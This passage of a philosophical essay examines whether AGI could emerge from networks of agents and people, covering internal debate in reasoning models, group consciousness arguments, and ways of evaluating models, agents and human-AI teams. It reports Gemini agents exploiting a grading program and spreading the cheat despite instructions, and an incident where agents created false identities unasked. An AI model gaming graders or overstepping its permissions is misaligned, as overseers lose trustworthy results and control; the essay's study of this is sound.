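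An ordinary company can do almost anything people can do, because people do its work. The rule rightly doesn't count this as AI capability. But the company could hand over one function after another until software proposes the strategy, hires people for site visits and sends the directors a plan to sign. The directors would still formally set the objectives, but if they never rejected a plan, the software would set the objectives in practice. An outsider couldn't learn this from the company's organisation chart. The company could become a patchwork AGI gradually rather than on a particular day.

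Some limit on the human share of the system is necessary. Without one, humanity with the internet would already qualify as a general intelligence, since it can perform every task that people routinely perform. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) informally describes superintelligence as more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. Humanity with the internet would meet that standard too, because it contains all of those organisations. MindBlog reports that Agüera y Arcas accepts a similar conclusion and regards corporations, religions and markets as superintelligences that already surround us. The word can be used that way, but then the arrival of superintelligence is no longer a prediction about AI.

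The rule is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, where Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". People who orchestrate the work are coordinating it, whereas under the rule the agents do the coordinating. The passages don't strictly contradict each other, because the rule describes one arrangement that would count and doesn't exclude others. But the rule leaves it unclear whether the economy Tomašev and colleagues consider likely would be a patchwork AGI.

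### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues support their view with an experiment on what happens inside a model. Evans and Agüera y Arcas were part of the team behind *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which studied *reasoning models*, models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including a close relative of each. Another model then read the chains of thought and marked where they resembled a conversation.

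After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions 34.5 percentage points more often than a related ordinary model, and shifted perspective 21.3 points more often. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. The ordinary models rarely did either, whatever their size. In one chemistry problem, the marking model identified five distinct voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions.

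To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues changed it directly in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity inside the network that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

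| Pattern for surprise | Correct answers on 1,024 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the pattern doubled the success rate and produced more questions, shifts of perspective and disagreements. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded small models for correct answers and proper formatting but not for dialogue, and the models still developed conversational habits. Models that had first practised on dialogues improved faster than those that had practised on monologues.

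This is good evidence that something about the conversational style improves reasoning, but weaker evidence that a society does the reasoning. Weakening the pattern suppressed the conversation but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so most of the model's original success didn't depend on conversation. Strengthening a random conversational pattern also helped much less than strengthening the one for surprise. Accuracy was only about 4 points higher than with a random unrelated pattern. Perhaps "Oh!" mostly makes a model check its work, although by Kim and colleagues' own breakdown, the checking and planning habits they measured account for less than a quarter of the gain. The rest could come from anything they did not measure, and debate is only one candidate.

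Evans and colleagues claim more than the experiment shows when they say that conversation "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models. The experiment manipulated conversation directly in one small model, on one arithmetic game. For the large models, the link between conversation and accuracy is a statistical estimate.

The finding supports the claim that good reasoning is organised like a conversation, but not that it takes more than one participant, because all the voices come from one set of weights in one run. If a model can hold a useful debate by itself, we have less reason to expect general intelligence to need a network of separate agents, which weakens the case for the distributed view.

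### How cheating spreads

*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes another experiment, which showed how a real group of agents behaved. Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running on its Gemini models. One agent found a way to exploit the program that graded the answers, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Although the agents had instructions not to cheat, 14% did, and a quarter reported the cheating.

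The spread of the trick suggests that an agent's behavior depends partly on its group. An agent that would never have found the trick itself could learn it from another, so testing each agent alone might miss some of the cheating.

It is harder to tell how much the group added. Some of the cheaters might have found the trick by themselves with more time, and only a comparison with agents working alone on the same conjectures could settle that.

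The test is a reason to study AI agents together, which people on every side of the debate could accept. But none of this shows that *intelligence* lies in the group, since an agent that copies a cheat has not become better at the task. It doesn't make the group an agent either, just as an office doesn't gain aims of its own when flu spreads through it along the same sort of network.

### Many copies of one model

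Unlike a society of people, a network of AI agents may consist of many copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage, because copies are less likely to work against each other. But copies may also make the same mistakes. Suppose three inspectors are each right about a roof 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, which is no better than one inspector.

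Copies of the same model can behave differently, but that doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. The Gemini agents began with the same conjectures and the same ban on cheating, yet some cheated, some reported it, and most did neither. Kim and colleagues found contrasting voices even within one chain of thought. But a gap in the training data affects all the copies and voices, so a cheerful voice and a sceptical one will both misjudge a kind of rot that the data didn't include.

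A better reply is that many jobs don't need different minds. The sailors who take bearings on Hutchins's ship could be identical twins, as long as they stand on opposite sides of it. Similarly, the warehouse copies are useful to each other because one has read the maintenance records and another has examined the pictures. The objection is therefore strongest where a network relies on its members to catch each other's mistakes, and much weaker where they divide up the work.

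Naam (2026) raises a related doubt in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, arguing that large numbers of agents mostly make a network faster rather than more intelligent. In the experiments he reviews, gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that there is less data than he would like.

When a computer can check solutions to a problem, many independent attempts can help. If each agent has a 1% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one of 100 agents succeeds is 63%. But if the solution needs an idea that the model never produces, a million copies working separately will all fail. A network can solve such a problem only if its members can build on each other's partial results.

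OpenAI's agents apparently did this in the Navier–Stokes effort, when researchers showed them the Euler result and passed ideas between groups. The effort is one of the best examples so far of a large network achieving something remarkable, but it doesn't refute Naam, because nobody has reported how far a hundred agents would have got with the same hints and more time.

### One firm in charge

Evans and colleagues hope that the parts of a mixed society will check each other, as branches of government do. But a single company could own the models, run the program that assigns the tasks and write the protocols. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a coordinating agent can in principle deal with every other agent directly, without the layers of managers that a large human organisation needs. This makes it easier for one owner to direct an enormous network, which would then be more like a department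 of a company than a society.

Supporters can answer that a firm is itself a collective, and that a group agent can think through many members while serving one owner. This answer preserves the claim that intelligence will belong to a collective. The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents all worked for OpenAI, for example, and the work was still spread across them. But the answer gives up the hope that power will be spread too, because dividing the work doesn't divide control. Who owns the network and who can stop it have to be checked separately.

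Tomašev and colleagues deliberately concentrate on the other possibility, an AGI that grows out of millions of separate transactions in a network. Developers who assemble an AGI from modules on purpose could in principle build in safeguards as they go, but nobody has that opportunity in such a network. Which kind is more likely depends partly on costs. Cheap, reliable protocols make it easier to buy a skill from a stranger, but they also make it easier for a large firm to manage everything itself, so they don't clearly favor markets over firms.

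### If one system outgrows the network

The patchwork argument starts from the limits of single agents. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete only software tasks that take people less than three hours. The best models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. As single agents improve, they need partners for fewer jobs, and if this continues, one system may become general before any network does.

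*Distributional AGI Safety* claims only that AGI may initially take the form of a patchwork. Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are scaling up a single AGI, new technical approaches, and AI that improves AI, and they say several could happen at once. Legg and Hutter, whose definition of intelligence suits the separate-agent view, are both among the paper's 14 authors. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, again lists agent coordination beside the other three.

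Falling computing costs could help either route, because a company could spend the savings on more agents or on a bigger model. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing needed for a fixed AI job gets four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

A very capable system might also choose to delegate routine work to cheaper agents, as a surgeon leaves paperwork to somebody else. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that economic transformation depends on thresholds in how agents coordinate, and not just on their skills. Both points suggest that networks will remain important. But if the surgeon could also do the paperwork, the hospital's division of labor doesn't show that surgical skill belongs to the hospital. To support the distributed view, a network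 has to do much more than its best member could do alone with the same tools and computing power.

As AI agents improve, they need people for fewer and narrower tasks, so an arrangement like the warehouse inspection comes closer to meeting Tomašev and colleagues' rule for human participation. But it also becomes less of a patchwork, because by the time the agents need people only for physical errands, the agent that hires the photographer may be able to do all the thinking by itself.

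## Whether a system with human parts could have a mind of its own

A network of people and machines could be very intelligent and still feel nothing. Whether it feels anything matters morally because something with experiences can perhaps be wronged, as a person or a dog can.

### Agency, awareness and experience

A company can meet List's conditions for agency without having feelings, because those conditions concern only how a system works. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, also accepts that groups can be aware of things. The FBI, for example, is aware of a fact in an investigation if it holds an explicit belief about it that it can use and report. In another of List's examples, a university is asleep, in a sense, during the vacation, when its offices are closed, its email servers send automatic replies, and only an emergency such as a scandal wakes it.

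List doubts that groups have *phenomenal consciousness*, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not to be a table. A full account of what a system does seems to leave open whether it is conscious in this sense, since we can describe without contradiction a being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing.

*Moral status* is a separate question. Something has moral status in its own right if its interests count for their own sake. For example, a dog's pain matters even if nobody values the dog, while a painting deserves care because people value it.

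### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English instructions for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the instructions to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the writing includes a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's answers. Yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. The instructions are a program, and a computer running it has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

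According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part, and the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does. But a company may not know what a Chinese letter says even though one of its clerks could read it. Similarly, the memorised program might be a second system in the man's head, with an understanding he doesn't share. Searle replies that the only reason to believe in such an understanding is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute. His objection is fair, but it leaves the systems reply unproven without refuting it.

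The story does show that a person can do a job inside a system perfectly without knowing what the system is doing, as Simon's children may have done with their index cards. So we can't judge whether the inspection as a whole understands anything from the photographer's ignorance of the report. We also can't conclude that the inspection is conscious because the photographer is.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, but he denies that a program alone could give a machine the brain's causal powers.

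### Block's nation of China

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for instance, is roughly the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince and want it to stop. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) tests this with an imaginary body like yours whose head contains a crowd of little men. Each man follows one rule from a table that describes how you work. One man acts only when the current state is G and input light 17 comes on. He then presses output button 191 and changes the state to M.

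Block next replaces the little men with a billion people in China, who have two-way radios and read the system's current state from satellites. Each person carries out one rule, though in many retellings each plays a neuron. For an hour, the nation and the artificial body would respond to everything as you would. If functionalism is true, the nation and body together would also feel pain as you would, which Block finds absurd.

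One objection is that a billion people are too few to do it. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's estimate that it would take at least 10^30,000,000. Even with one person per neuron, it would take about 100 billion. Our sense that the nation feels nothing may therefore come from picturing something far too simple.

Another objection is that a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem capable of feeling either. Block answers that we know brains can have experiences because we have both brains and experiences. We have no such knowledge about the nation, and we can explain its winces without assuming pain because its designers built it to mimic us. The same caution applies to a language model that reports feelings, since it learned from people's reports of their own feelings.

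The strongest objection comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. As Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues summarise it in *Debating Functionalism (Block, Chalmers) (Part One)*, Block would have to explain what a creature halfway between you and the nation experiences. Suppose we replaced your neurons one at a time with people who did the same work. If your pain faded gradually, you would still insist it was as bad as ever, so you would be badly wrong about your own mind while reasoning normally about everything else. If it vanished all at once, a single replacement would have ended it. Block could accept either result, but neither is easier to believe than that a nation could feel pain.

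### Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States

Block's nation is imaginary, but Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues about a real one. A materialist, in his sense, holds that we are conscious because the matter we consist of is organised in the right way. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked very differently.
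3. Some of these aliens could consist of separate parts, so a group spread out in space could be conscious.
4. Since rabbits are conscious, such a group wouldn't have to be very clever.
5. The United States is a group of this kind, with the features that materialists usually consider important.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel invents two species to support the third premise. "Supersquids" think with a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but ten million insects do the work of their brains.

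To support the fifth premise, he compares quantities of information. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 in total. The country has about 3 × 10^8 people, each with about 10^8 light-sensitive cells in an eye, and they spend most of their time looking at things that people have made or arranged. If only one part in 300 of this stimulation counts as information passing between people, that also gives 10^14 connections. The country also uses information to pursue goals and monitor itself. It watches for dangerous asteroids, counts its population and negotiates with other countries.

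The comparison of quantities is the weakest part. A driver who looks at a bridge receives information from its builders, but the builders, many of whom may be dead, receive nothing back. Neurons in a brain are connected in loops, so signals can return to the neurons that sent them.

Andy Clark, who counts Otto's notebook as part of Otto's mind, has argued that consciousness probably stays in the head because it needs very fast, synchronised activity. Schwitzgebel replies that this would exclude aliens who thought as well as we do but more slowly. He similarly asks people who think consciousness needs neurons what it is about neurons that matters. Block considers one possible answer, the chemical signals between neurons, in a recent paper discussed in SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025). He concludes that if biology is crucial, explaining why will take a breakthrough.

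The strongest objection, which Chalmers suggested but didn't endorse, is that the country's abilities may come mostly from those of individual people, and only slightly from how they are connected. Two people who steer an artificial mammoth by talking to each other don't seem to create a third mind, however clever the mammoth appears. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's brain also relies on specialised parts, such as those that detect a snake, and that 300 million people exchange far more information than two do. But a single citizen can do most of the kinds of thinking that the country does, whereas no part of a rabbit's visual system could run the rabbit's life alone. So I think the objection weakens the fifth premise considerably but doesn't refute it.

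### Rules against minds within minds

One way to exclude conscious nations is to rule that nothing conscious can have conscious parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam adopted a rule like this for pain, so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as a single creature in pain. Taken strictly, it would also mean that a pregnant woman feels nothing if her fetus can feel pain. Putnam could limit the rule to parts that help produce the whole's mental organisation, but Block has a counterexample to that too. In it, tiny people fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. You move to their region of space and eat food made of these ships, and after a few years your body is made mostly of them. Your brain works as before, so it is hard to believe you have stopped feeling pain.

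François Kammerer has proposed a more refined principle that would let materialists deny that the United States is conscious. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that the principle may not rule out consciousness in real groups, makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and looks ad hoc.

*Integrated information theory* includes a rule of this kind. The theory measures how much more a system's parts, taken together, determine the system's own past and future states than they would if the system were cut at its weakest point. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three connected units. One unit alone scores 0.06, a pair that includes it scores 0.17, and all three together score 0.13. Under the *exclusion postulate*, only the highest-scoring of several overlapping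 candidates is conscious, so only the pair qualifies.

Without a rule like this, every head might contain billions of nearly identical minds. A brain missing one neuron is almost as integrated as the whole brain, and there are about 100 billion ways to leave one out.

In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch apply the theory to two people in conversation. Each brain is far more integrated than the pair, so there are two experiences and no joint one. But suppose each brain scores 50 for integration, and surgeons connect the two with more and more fibres.

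| Connection between the brains | Each brain | The pair | Who is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 50 | 1 | Two people |
| Many fibres | 50 | 49.9 | Two people |
| Slightly more fibres | 50 | 50.1 | One merged mind |

The numbers are invented, but Koch accepts the result. In an interview with Mind Matters (2025), he predicts an "abrupt transition" at which both people disappear and a single mind with four hemispheres takes their place. His interviewer, Michael Egnor, objected that twins joined at the brain already provide a test. Such twins would refute Koch only if their connection were above the threshold for this transition, which nobody can yet calculate.

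In Schwitzgebel's stranger version, if an election with enough voters and ballot measures became more integrated than a human brain, all the voters would lose consciousness. A single postal vote could be enough to cause this. The voters would still chat, complain and report headaches, so no one could discover the change by asking them.

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues that the theory must give up either exclusion or the claim that consciousness is intrinsic, meaning that it doesn't depend on what surrounds a system. Under exclusion, one of two physically identical brains could be conscious and the other not, because the other was part of a more integrated system.

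### What the theories imply for a company

List doubts that companies are conscious even without exclusion, because he thinks they are poorly integrated. Their departments work fairly independently, and most of the thinking happens inside individual people. If half the directors started to behave at random, the others would carry on in a reasonably orderly way. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though their experience would probably differ greatly from their members'.

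List's reasons may apply less to a company made up mostly of software, which can exchange information much faster than directors can. But integrated information theory concerns physical connections, so a researcher would have to examine the chips and cables rather than counting messages.

Other theories give different results, several of which List discusses:

| What consciousness requires | Could a company or mixed system have it? |
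|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Yes, and perhaps a thermostat could too |
| Representing one's own beliefs and aims | Yes, if its procedures do this |
| A living brain | No, only its members could |
| A "global workspace" that gathers information and shares it across the system | Yes, with the right organisation |
| High integrated information, with exclusion | Only if it is more integrated than any of its members |

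None of these theories has enough support to settle the question. Under most of them, the warehouse inspection is unlikely to have a mind of its own, because its members exchange a few messages and then part.

### Would the whole count morally?

List and Pettit hold that only individual people, and perhaps individual animals, matter for their own sake. Groups can have rights, but only where those rights serve individuals. A company's right to sign contracts passes this test easily. Its right to spend freely on election campaigns, which the US Supreme Court upheld in the *Citizens United* case, is harder to justify.

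Critics asked why only individuals should count if the same definition of agency covers both individuals and groups. List answers that individuals are conscious and groups are not, or only barely. This is a principled difference, but it depends on whether the theory of consciousness behind it is correct.

Someone could instead give group agents limited standing of their own, either because they might have a little experience or because having goals matters even without experience. Pettit has moved some way towards the first premise. *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) reports that he now endorses a mild form of group consciousness, though it is not entirely clear whether he means experience. The second premise is harder to defend, because it is hard to say how a setback could be bad for something that feels nothing.

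Suppose a company of 1,000 people had experiences. If exclusion holds, the company and its members can't be conscious at the same time, so their interests never compete. The moral problem would be the merger, which would end 1,000 conscious lives to begin one. If exclusion is false, the company is one more conscious subject alongside its 1,000 members. Its interests could then sometimes outweigh theirs, just as one person's life can outweigh a minor inconvenience to many others. Closing the company to save each employee five minutes might be wrong because of the harm to the company.

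It would take much more to justify seriously harming a member. We would need to know that the company feels something and what is good or bad for it. Having a profit target doesn't show that a company suffers when it loses money. Schwitzgebel is similarly cautious about what it would feel like for a country to enforce an embargo, and he says he doesn't know whether conscious groups would have rights.

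Another danger is counting the same people repeatedly. Twenty employees can form 1,048,555 different groups of two or more. Few of these would be agents, but a company could still multiply its claims by reorganising its staff into overlapping committees. Anyone who gives groups standing of their own therefore needs a rule for which groups count. Exclusion is the most exact rule available, despite its odd results.

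The warehouse photographer can certainly be hurt, but there is almost no evidence that the inspection as a whole can be. The company therefore can't justify sending the photographer up an unsafe ladder by saying it serves the interests of a larger mind.

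## What to test: the model, the model with tools, or the model with people

An evaluator has to decide what to include in a test of the warehouse inspection, but can leave open whether the inspection has a mind. A good score for the model doesn't guarantee that an AI agent built on it is safe, and a good agent may be of little use to a manager who ignores its reports.

### Three kinds of test

To test the *model alone*, an evaluator might show it 200 photographs of roofs, half of them with damage that a surveyor has confirmed, and count the right answers. This test is cheap, and anyone can repeat it when the next model comes out. But it doesn't measure what the model would do with a budget and a hiring website.

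To test the *agent with its tools*, the evaluator gives it the whole job, including a budget and a simulated website, and records what it does. This test would reveal a task description that sends somebody up an unsafe ladder. METR's task-length measurements are tests of this kind. The result depends on the harness as well as the model, so an agent that fails with clumsy tools may succeed with better ones.

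To test *people with and without AI*, the evaluator randomly assigns managers to inspect warehouses with or without the agent's help, and compares how much damage each group finds. Researchers call the difference *uplift*.

| Unit | Question the test can answer | Risks it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Which abilities and habits come with the weights? | Harm done through tools, and harmless answers that somebody puts to bad use |
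| AI agent with its tools | What will the software do with a whole job if nobody steps in? | People who trust it too much, misread it or misuse it |
| People with and without AI | How much does AI change what people achieve? | Rare failures, and what the agent does when nobody is watching |

Safety engineers traditionally work near the bottom of this table. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers judge together with its roads, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced models is mostly "upstream", meaning that it looks for dangers that don't depend on a particular use, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

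The choice of tasks can also draw a boundary. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee. The warehouse agent has no hands, but it could hire someone to make the coffee. It would then pass only if that person counts as one of its tools. Some definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard as a value judgment about which work matters.

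### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most questions about safety make no sense for a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email persuades someone to click on a link or open an attachment. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. The model could avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write emails for anyone.

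The argument applies wherever the harm depends on what somebody does with an answer. The model lacks that information, so further training can't teach it to decide correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly sit outside the model. Email scanners, for instance, can stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. They also want to change the purpose of *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. In their view, any model can be misused, so red teaming should instead give early warning of what attackers have become able to do. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little to gain from discovering an attack it can't prevent.

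The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also allow a few exceptions, such as a model that reproduces copyrighted text from memory. They had listed intimate images made without consent as another, until a reader pointed out that the model has no way to verify consent. Many developers block all intimate images anyway. Blocking all emails would be absurd, so the case for a safeguard inside the model depends partly on how much legitimate use it would prevent.

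In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepts several of these points but objects to the blanket statement. Some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and it takes judgment to tell which. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on the model useless.

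AI agents have since strengthened O'Keefe's side. An agent that both writes the email and builds the fake web page has the information that a chatbot lacked, although a criminal can still divide the work among agents so that each sees only a harmless piece. In the AISI incident of July 2026, nobody had asked for false identities, so it wasn't misuse. In AISI's later simulations, some models overstepped more often than others. That tendency is a property of the model, just as braking distance on a standard track is a property of a car. But braking distance alone can't predict how many accidents a car will have, and the consequences of the incident similarly depended on the internet access that the testers had allowed and the monitor they hadn't built.

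### Trials with novices, programmers and radiologists

Narayanan and Kapoor also want evaluators to measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what people could do without it. Measuring it requires a trial with people. They criticise an OpenAI study of biological threats for comparing AI with the internet only as a source of information, when an attacker would also need a laboratory and materials.

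*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) went further and had 153 novices do laboratory work. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Few people in either group finished the main sequence of tasks, and AI made no clear difference to how many did. Those with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, a written test of the models could not have shown how little of their knowledge novices would turn into finished work.

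*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The 16 programmers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

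That trial used the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI than without it, and the newcomers needed 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these may be the tasks on which AI helps most.

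The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find a fair comparison group. One option is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This shows how much a better model helps people who already have a good one, but not how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

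A cheaper method is to ask people how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of the gain in the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the gap may come from tasks that AI speeds up but that hardly matter, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a researcher could have read from a table. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own gains.

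Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a much larger medical trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. About 106,000 Swedish women had breast screening, either with two radiologists reading each scan or with a procedure that included AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The procedure with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work.

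Screening finds some slow cancers that would never have harmed anyone, so a higher detection rate isn't necessarily better for patients. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which screening had presumably missed or which had grown quickly. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial is strong evidence of how well the whole procedure works, which is what a hospital needs to know before adopting it. It doesn't separate the value of the AI's marks from the value of its decision about how many radiologists should read each scan. It also didn't include a group whose scans only the AI read, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

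### Scoring a person and an AI together

A test that leaves out the AI working alone can hide how much the person adds to the AI's score. Suppose the manager judges 100 roofs and gets 60 right, the AI gets 70 right by itself, and the two together get 75. The pair beats the manager by 15 points and the AI by 5.

One way to divide the credit is to average the points each adds across the two orders in which they could join, starting from a score of zero. If the manager joins first, he adds 60 points and the AI adds 15. If the AI joins first, it adds 70 and the manager adds 5. The AI's average contribution is (15 + 70) / 2 = 42.5 points and the manager's is (60 + 5) / 2 = 32.5, which add up to their joint score of 75. Economists call each average a *Shapley value*.

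Suppose the pair gets only 65 right. This can happen if the manager overrules the AI on 15 roofs and is right about 5 but wrong about the other 10.

| | Pair gets 75 | Pair gets 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the manager alone (60) | +15 | +5 |
| Gain over the AI alone (70) | +5 | −5 |
| Credit to the AI | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| Credit to the manager | 32.5 | 27.5 |

In the second case, the company would get better results by leaving the manager out. A trial that compared managers with and without AI wouldn't show this. It would look like a success, because AI still helps the manager. The division of credit doesn't show it either. It is a method for sharing a reward rather than deciding whom to include, and it still gives the manager 27.5 points.

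The credit also depends on the starting point. If the only answers are "sound" and "damaged", and half the roofs are damaged, tossing a coin will get about 50 right. If we count only the points above 50, the pair that gets 75 right has 25 points to share. The AI gets 17.5 of them and the manager gets 7.5. This lowers the manager's share of the credit from 43% to 30% without any change in the answers.

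### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It uses *augmentation* to mean that the pair does better than the person alone, and *synergy* to mean that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. To compare different tasks, it expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

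Across the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, pairs of a person and an AI beat people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. One experiment used the same design for several tasks, and the results differed greatly by task. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. Across all the experiments, when the person was better than the AI, the pair beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

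Most of those experiments were about older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI (models that produce text or images).

| Average difference, in standard deviations | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

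The studies behind the two columns hardly overlap, so the agreement is striking. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis include a score for the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person improved on the AI's result. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

These averages don't mean that people should step aside. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, and dividing the work may be better. The 2026 analysis found higher scores where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those studies may have differed in other ways too. Comparing the pair with the better performer is also slightly unfair, since that performer may have been partly lucky.

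Mixed groups can also benefit when their members make different mistakes. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that mixed groups did better than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the mistakes of people and AI systems tended to cancel out. Groups of several people and several models did best. The diagnoses were for more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions, not for patients in a clinic.

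In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), the economists Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson argue that researchers should do much more *centaur evaluation*, in which people and AI solve the test tasks together. Developers improve whatever the standard tests measure, so joint tests would encourage them to build AI that makes people more capable, whereas tests without people encourage AI that replaces them. Joint tests can also directly measure whether an AI system is helpful and easy to understand, qualities that mean little without a person to help. And they are closer to how many people use AI.

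The main drawback of joint tests is the time they take. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 75%, a researcher needs about 1,250 independent attempts in each group. A developer can run a model that many times overnight, whereas 2,500 roof inspections by managers might take a year, and the model would be out of date by then. A joint test can also make a dangerous agent look safe. If a software maintainer rejects an agent's malicious code, the pair has done well, but the agent will try the same thing on somebody less careful. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal is therefore better used to supplement tests of agents than to replace them.

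### From one worker to a whole company

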